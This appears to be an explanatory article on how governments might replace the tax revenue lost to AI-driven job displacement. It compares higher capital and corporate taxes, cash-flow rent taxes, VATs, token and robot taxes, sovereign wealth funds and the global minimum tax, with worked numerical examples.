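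A government that borrowed to avoid cuts could also lose lenders' trust and have to make many years' worth of cuts at once. This happened in Greece after 2010. Its economy shrank by about a quarter, unemployment passed 27 percent, and there were riots and several changes of government. Greece nevertheless remained a democracy, with help from large loans from the IMF and other European countries. If AI weakened the budgets of many rich countries at the same time, it isn't clear who could lend on that scale.

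## Whether other taxes could replace the lost revenue

Governments have many possible ways to replace the lost revenue, though Ramli reportedly thinks that the world's most powerful people see the tax shortfall coming and have no answer to it. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from a water fee for data centres to a wealth tax. On paper, a government could replace a moderate loss without extreme tax rates. This would be much harder if AI became very cheap or if foreign companies made most of the profits.

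### The tax rate that closes the gap

Suppose a government loses revenue worth 1 percent of GDP, which is between the 0.7 and 1.6 percent lost in the earlier examples where AI puts a tenth of workers out of a job. If national income is 100 (treated here as equal to GDP), owners receive 40 and pay 15 percent of it, or 6, in tax. To collect 7 from the same 40, the government would have to raise the rate to 17.5 percent.

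This ignores how owners respond. They may report profits abroad, put off selling shares or invest less, so the income that the government can tax shrinks. Let *k* be the fraction of that income that disappears for each percentage point added to the rate. The new rate *t*, in percent, then has to satisfy

$$40 \times \frac{t}{100} \times \bigl(1 - k\,(t - 15)\bigr) = 7$$

| Capital income lost per added point | Tax rate needed | Capital income left |
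|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 40.0 |
| 1% | 18.1% | 38.8 |
| 2% | 19.0% | 36.8 |
| 3% | 23.3% | 30.0 |
| 4% | No rate is high enough | – |

In the last row, a rate of 20 percent raises the most revenue, but that is 0.4 of the 1.0 the government needs. The loss rates are assumptions, and the true loss rate depends on the tax and on whether other countries raise theirs too. If the income disappears because owners invest less, workers have less equipment and earn less, and at the illustrative rate the government loses another 26 cents for every dollar their pay falls.

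Lost revenue is easier to replace when wages turn into profits, because the extra profits can be taxed. In the earlier case where the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent, taxing the larger capital income at 17.2 percent restores revenue to its earlier level, if owners don't change their behaviour in response.

### Profits, capital gains and inheritances

In practice, US taxes on capital would have to rise by a larger percentage than the example implies. About a fifth of US individual income tax comes from business and investment income, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). That is roughly $530 billion a year. Adding corporate tax of about $350 billion brings federal revenue from capital to a little under 3 percent of GDP, half of what the example assumes. Raising another 1 percent of GDP, or about $320 billion, would mean increasing those taxes by more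 than a third.

The simplest way to replace the revenue is to raise the corporate tax rate. In December 2024 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that each additional percentage point would raise about $136 billion over ten years. Price and Suresh say that doubling the 21 percent rate would put it roughly level with the rates on labour. At the CBO's estimate per point, that would raise less than $300 billion a year. The actual amount would probably be lower, because companies gain more from avoiding tax when rates are high. Shareholders would bear most of the cost at first, and workers would bear some of it later if companies invested less.

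Capital gains offer more room to raise revenue, because so much of them goes untaxed. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Ron Wyden that would tax very rich people every year on the rise in their shares' value, whether or not they sell. Other bills would tax high earners' gains like wages, or stop heirs from escaping tax on gains that built up before they inherited.

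Economists disagree about how much the rich already pay. Dynan and colleagues cite Liscow's estimate that existing taxes reach about 60 percent of the top 0.1 percent's economic income, which includes gains on unsold assets. They also cite Boll, Saez and Zucman, who find that California's billionaires paid income tax worth only 0.2 percent of their wealth a year. Both estimates could be right, since most of the top 0.1 percent aren't billionaires. Liscow wants higher rates and an end to the inheritance rule, which wouldn't require annual valuations or untested constitutional arguments. Saez and Zucman back a proposed California tax of 5 percent of billionaires' wealth, paid over five years.

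Barhoumi and colleagues recommend taxing capital income mainly through individuals, with safeguards against avoidance. A German who owns shares in an American AI company owes German tax on the dividends wherever the company books its profit, and it is harder for a person to move to a tax haven than for a company to move a patent there. But this helps Germany only to the extent that Germans own the shares.

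The main objection to all these taxes is that they would lead people to save and invest less, which would slow economic growth. This is a good objection to taxing the ordinary return on a new data centre, but a much weaker one to taxing monopoly profits or gains that investors have already made.

### Taxing economic rent

Economic rent is attractive to tax because investors would invest even without it, but it is hard to separate from ordinary profit. A cash-flow tax separates the two by letting a company deduct the whole cost of an investment at once, with no deduction for interest.

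Say a company invests $100 and the tax rate is 21 percent. Deducting the $100 saves it $21 in tax. If the normal return is 8 percent and the project pays back $108 a year later, the company owes $22.68, which is the $21 plus 8 percent interest. The government only gets its money back with interest, so the normal return is in effect untaxed. If the project pays back $200 instead, the company owes $42, and the extra $19.32 is a tax on the rent.

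The United States already does part of this by letting companies deduct equipment immediately, but they can usually deduct interest too. If this company had borrowed the $100 at 8 percent, it would save another $1.68 in tax, so the government would be subsidising an ordinary investment. Muresianu favours a corporate tax that falls mainly on above-normal profits, with full deductions for labour and capital. Wamhoff and colleagues would rather undo the immediate deduction, but they too want tight limits on deducting interest.

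Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, point out that a proper cash-flow tax is difficult in practice because it has to treat losses like gains, which means the government would have to pay companies for their losses. The leading AI developers are spending far more than they earn, so the Treasury would currently be sending them money. A high profit may also be the reward for a risk that could have gone badly, and taxing it as rent would discourage future risk-taking.

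Nobody has a good estimate of how much a tax on economic rent would raise from AI. Korinek and Lockwood say such taxes can raise only limited revenue in today's economy, but expect them to matter more as labour's share of income declines. If competition makes AI cheap, there will be far less rent to tax, and the government will also have the most lost revenue to replace.

### Taxing spending

The United States is the only developed country without a VAT, so it has an obvious new source of revenue. In December 2024 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a 5 percent VAT on a broad range of goods and services would raise about $3.4 trillion over ten years, a little under 1 percent of GDP. The average OECD country already collects nearly seven times that share from VAT, at higher rates, so it has less room to raise more this way.

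Korinek and Lockwood think consumption taxes should take over from taxes on labour if AI displaces many workers. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off levy on existing wealth. If the consumption tax is a fraction *c* of the price before tax, the equivalent rate on both is

$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

A 20 percent VAT works like a 16.7 percent tax on future wages plus a 16.7 percent tax on existing savings. The tax on savings makes a VAT useful when wages shrink, because people with wealth pay it whenever they spend that wealth. Retired people who paid income tax years ago on the money they saved also pay it.

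The usual objection to a VAT is that it takes a larger share of poorer households' income, because they spend more of what they earn. A government can compensate by sending everyone a fixed payment, but the VAT rate would then have to be higher to replace the same amount of lost revenue. It could also tax each person's income minus their net saving, at rates that rise with spending.

Korinek and Lockwood also prove that, in their model, a government can replace a tax on capital income with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. The proof assumes that nobody has trouble borrowing and that workers' relative productivity never changes. These assumptions fit AI poorly, because a laid-off analyst may be unable to borrow and AI changes whose skills are worth paying for. The result is still a good reason to prefer consumption taxes in general, but it doesn't show who would lose during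 a labour-market upheaval.

A consumption tax could also take years to replace the lost revenue, because owners who save most of their gains pay little of it at first, while the government loses the tax on wages immediately. Dynan and colleagues see an advantage in this delay, because a government that acts only after owners have earned large returns can still tax those returns when the owners spend them.

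### What to tax early and what to tax late

Korinek and Lockwood's main argument is about the order of these reforms. In their first stage, AI does much of the work but people still do the spending. In the second, independent AI systems reinvest most of what they produce, as in the extreme case described earlier. The table shows the role Korinek and Lockwood give each tax.

| | Today | Stage 1: people work little but still consume | Stage 2: AI also uses most resources |
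|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | Main | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Tax on consumption | Supporting | Main | Irrelevant |
| Tax on capital income | Supporting | Supporting | Main |

Taxing computing power or robots in the first stage would make the economy poorer by discouraging investment that still serves consumers. Korinek and Lockwood compare it to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. The argument reverses in the second stage, because people gain little from growth that AI systems reinvest in themselves. Taxing the machines then becomes the only way to raise revenue from that growth.

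They treat the second stage like deciding how many fish to catch from a growing stock, where taking more now leaves less for later. In a simple version, the best annual tax rate on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 percent. The tax applies to the whole stock, so if the capital earned 10 percent a year, the tax would take two-fifths of that income and let the stock grow by 6 percent.

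The 4 percent comes from a very stylised model and is no guide to present policy. The order of the stages is more useful, though following it depends on governments noticing when one stage ends and the next begins. Governments would also impose the heaviest taxes on capital after its owners had become extremely powerful, if people still controlled capital at all. Korinek and Lockwood partly address this problem by recommending that governments acquire shares early.

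Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council. The article's advice to avoid taxing AI equipment for now would suit an AI company, but it follows from standard tax theory, and Anthropic had no say in the article.

### Robots, computing power and tokens

Taxes on AI itself appeal to people who want AI companies to pay for the disruption. Barhoumi and colleagues advise against "blunt 'robot taxes'" and prefer taxes that capture rent, meaning profit beyond what a company needs to justify investing, while distorting investment as little as possible. Under a robot tax, a company that gains only slightly from a machine would pay as much as one that makes a large profit from it.

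Deciding what counts as replacing a worker is also difficult. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that adopts AI and hires fewer junior lawyers without dismissing anyone. A tax on automation layoffs would miss this, although the employment data mostly show slower hiring. Even if the tax stopped an established company from automating, a new competitor could use machines from the start and never have staff to replace.

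Supporters reply that the tax code already favours machines. In Wamhoff and colleagues' example, a company that borrows $500,000 for a machine deducts the full price immediately, while a company that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years deducts the wages over those ten years. Muresianu argues there is no bias because companies can always deduct wages in full. The disagreement is mostly about debt. A company that pays cash for a machine deducts the price when it pays, as it does with wages, so removing the deduction for interest would address much of the complaint. But employers and employees together also pay a 15.3 percent payroll tax on most wages, which doesn't apply to machines.

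Robot taxes also have a more theoretical defence. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Stiglitz showing that taxing technologies that replace workers can steer companies towards ones that make workers more productive. Such a tax is worthwhile when compensating the losers in other ways is costly, but it stops working once AI has made most labour nearly worthless.

A token tax would charge for AI use by counting tokens, the pieces of text or other data that models process. Providers already count tokens to bill customers, but each company defines its own, so the same request can produce different counts on different models, and companies could change how they count to reduce their tax. Leahey (2026) notes critically that Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act instead taxes "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data. Data size can be a poor measure of processing,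 since a short question that takes a model an hour to answer may involve less data than a photograph.

Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes only on consumers' use of AI, because a tax on business use would build up at each step of production. Exempting business use makes sense for a consumption tax, but it leaves out the AI that replaces accountants and claims handlers, since their employers buy it. The government would have to raise the money by taxing those firms' sales to consumers.

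Even then, the tax rates would look absurd because AI is so cheap. In the earlier example, AI does $1 million of tax-preparation work for $50,000 and eliminates $700,000 of wages that yielded about $182,000 in tax. Replacing that revenue would require a 364 percent tax on the AI service. Households could easily afford it, since they would pay $232,000 in total, less than a quarter of the old price, but it is hard to imagine a legislature voting for such a high rate.

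Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes proposals by progressives in Congress that range from token taxes to Senator Elizabeth Warren's tax on data centres' energy use. Electricity is easier to measure than tokens, though a data centre with its own power plant may not have a utility's meter. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens if AI caused mass unemployment and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, and care for children and older people.

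These proposals come from individual legislators and need support from a Congress and president who have so far been more interested in cutting taxes. The US government began charging one AI-related tax in January 2026, a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, so it does little to replace tax on American wages.

RAND's Price and Suresh recommend a broader set of measures, including curbing the profit shifting described earlier and relying more on corporate and excise taxes. They would consider regulation, special taxes or even nationalisation if a few firms make enormous profits. They also suggest preparing a universal income programme, but only with a solid source of funding. According to Dynan and colleagues, paying each person $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal revenue. Wenger would seek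 a new tax base but also protect the existing one with reforms that raise demand for workers.

### The case against an apocalypse clause

Some of those who would pay higher taxes on capital have proposed them. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper suggesting higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income and perhaps on "sustained AI-driven returns", according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario*. OpenAI also raised the idea of a national wealth fund and taxes related to automated labour. The investor Vinod Khosla, whom Dynan and colleagues quote, expects labour's share of the economy to fall sharply and asks whether capital gains should lose their lower tax rate.

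Khosla and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have also called for drastic tax cuts for workers, according to Bunn and Muresiano. Such cuts would make hiring people cheaper, but they would open a far larger revenue gap than AI is likely to cause soon. Abolishing payroll tax, for example, would reduce the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 percent and cost the federal government about 5.7 percent of GDP a year. Replacing that revenue by taxing capital alone would require raising the 15 percent rate in the worked example to 29 percent, even if owners didn't respond to the increase.

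Bunn and Muresiano of the Tax Foundation think this discussion is premature. Workers' share of net national income has stayed roughly stable through a century of labour-saving inventions. In 2025 American employers made about 63 million hires, and about 63 million people left or lost jobs, so the layoffs that make the news are a small part of job turnover. If AI does save a lot of work, people might take the benefit as a four-day week.

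They also argue that early American governments taxed imports and whisky because ports and distilleries were easy to watch. Better technology then made it possible to tax almost everybody's income or spending, with lower rates on a broader base. In their view, a tax on tokens or computing power would go back to singling out a few products and penalise companies for adopting something useful.

Bunn and Muresiano think existing taxes will catch the gains from AI when they turn into income. High share prices are not taxable profit yet, but investors will owe capital gains tax when they sell. Property tax from Loudoun County's many data centres helped the Virginia county reduce residents' tax bills in 2025. For displaced workers, Bunn and Muresiano would improve ordinary unemployment insurance. A special federal programme for people who lost jobs to trade reached few of them, partly because it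 was hard to prove why someone had been laid off, and proving that AI was responsible would be just as hard.

This argument is persuasive about token taxes and special benefit programmes but weaker on revenue. The count of 63 million hires doesn't measure what the new jobs pay, and gains that investors pass on to their heirs still escape income tax. Growth in a county with a cluster of data centres is also weak evidence about a country that uses AI running elsewhere.

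The Tax Foundation's Muresianu supports a VAT that would replace part of the income tax, regardless of how AI affects the economy. Korinek and Lockwood assume that AI will transform the economy and reach nearly the same conclusion. A reform that both sides support is a better place to start than a tax on robots, but Muresianu would use some of the VAT revenue to cut income tax, and that portion couldn't also replace revenue lost to AI.

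A conditional tax may be a better option than Bunn and Muresiano suggest. If a law automatically raised taxes on capital when labour's share of income fell below a set level, nobody would need to prove that AI had caused any particular layoff. The increase would not take effect if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Investors would still anticipate a possible increase, which could discourage some investment in advance.

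### Public ownership

If more of the country's income goes to shareholders, the government could collect some of it by owning shares itself. Dynan and colleagues see several advantages in this over a higher tax rate. Congress can cut a tax with a narrow majority, but selling off a public stake would be harder. Companies also try hard to reduce their taxable profit, largely to pay shareholders more, and a government that owned shares would benefit too.

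Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of the most ambitious plan in June 2026. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that it would give the federal government a 50 percent share in leading AI companies. The companies would pay a one-time tax in their own stock. According to Wamhoff and colleagues, the plan's sovereign wealth fund would start with about $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year, or around $1,000 for each American.

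That payment is about $350 billion a year, slightly more than 1 percent of GDP. It would just about close the gap in the worked example if the Treasury kept it, but the bill sends it to the public. The $7 trillion also reflects share prices in the middle of a boom. Many of these companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its payments, and it would shrink in any year its shares grew in value by less than 5 percent.

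Existing shareholders would bear the cost, and one objection is that investors would expect it to happen again. In theory, an unexpected levy on existing wealth does no damage, because nobody can respond to it. Korinek and Lockwood consider such levies impractical because a government can't credibly promise to impose one only once. They prefer a fund that buys shares with tax revenue. The fund would earn little if AI disappointed and a lot if AI transformed the economy, which is when the government would be losing revenue from taxes on wages.

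Buying shares takes money the government doesn't have. If it borrowed to buy them, as Japan's government has in effect done for decades, taxpayers would lose when share prices fell. Much of the gain in a company's value may also come before it is listed. Privately held firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to Trammell and Patel, whom Dynan and colleagues cite. Politicians might use the fund to favour certain companies. A passive fund run by an independent board would reduce that risk, though a later Congress could change the rules.

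### Mobile capital and the global minimum tax

Governments tax labour heavily partly because workers seldom emigrate to avoid tax. Bastani, an economist at the Swedish research institute IFAU, thinks a capital tax high enough to offset a large fall in labour's share of income would need worldwide coordination, which he doesn't expect. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the researcher Bogenschneider disagrees, noting that high-tax countries have plenty of capital and economic activity, while many low-tax countries have little.

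That observation is true but doesn't prove much, because rich countries can charge high taxes for the same reasons that companies want to be there. Bogenschneider's point about deductions is stronger. A company can deduct what it spends on expanding, so a high rate falls mainly on profits it doesn't plan to reinvest. This may protect factories and offices, but it does less to stop companies from shifting profits abroad.

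The global minimum tax is the main attempt to stop that. Under the original plan, if a large multinational paid less than 15 percent in some country, that country could collect the difference. If it didn't, the parent company's home country could, and if that country didn't either, the other countries where the group operated could. The OECD estimated in 2024 that this would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year worldwide. That is less than 0.2 percent of world GDP, so even the full version would have covered only a small part of a large loss.

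In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the second and third of those charges, because the United States has its own minimum taxes. The first charge still applies. Suppose an American AI company has customers and displaces workers in Germany but books its European profit in Ireland. Ireland can bring the tax on that profit up to 15 percent. Germany gets none of that revenue, and it can't collect the tax itself if Ireland chooses not to.

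Some countries have turned to digital services taxes, which charge a small percentage of a company's sales to local customers. Sales are harder to shift abroad than profits, but these taxes raise little money. In the earlier example, a British accounting firm spent £3 million a year on a foreign AI service, and the Treasury lost £1.57 million in tax. If the UK applied its 2 percent digital services tax to that purchase, it would recover £60,000. The US government also treats these taxes as discrimination against American companies, and Canada dropped its own in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

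A country that imports AI can still charge VAT and tax its residents' investment income without another government's permission. Its own citizens would in effect be making up for profits that went abroad.

### The people who would pay

Ramzanali reports that five large technology companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ending all of these breaks would raise about 0.2 percent of GDP if the companies didn't change their behaviour in response. He also cites polls in which 64 percent of voters in battleground states favoured new taxes on AI and large technology companies, and 69 percent of working-class voters favoured taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. Advocacy groups published both polls, and support for a tax tends to fall once people hear how it would affect prices. Even so, ordinary voters don't seem to be the main obstacle to such taxes.

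Owners would have more money to spend on politics just as a government needed more tax from them. Trammell and Patel argue that if workers lose economic power, they will lose political power too, which is a reason to act before the shift is large. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed progressive tax, they will end up with a bad one "designed by a mob". Supporting a tax in principle is easy, so a better test of companies' support is whether they back a specific bill that sets a rate.

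Governments have created new taxes after earlier economic upheavals, though sometimes late, as Weinzierl (2025) notes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*. Axios is more hopeful that Congress would act quickly in an emergency, since it did so with the bank rescue in 2008 and pandemic relief in 2020. But both laws were funded by borrowing. Replacing the tax on wages would require Congress to raise taxes, possibly during a slump, when it usually cuts them.
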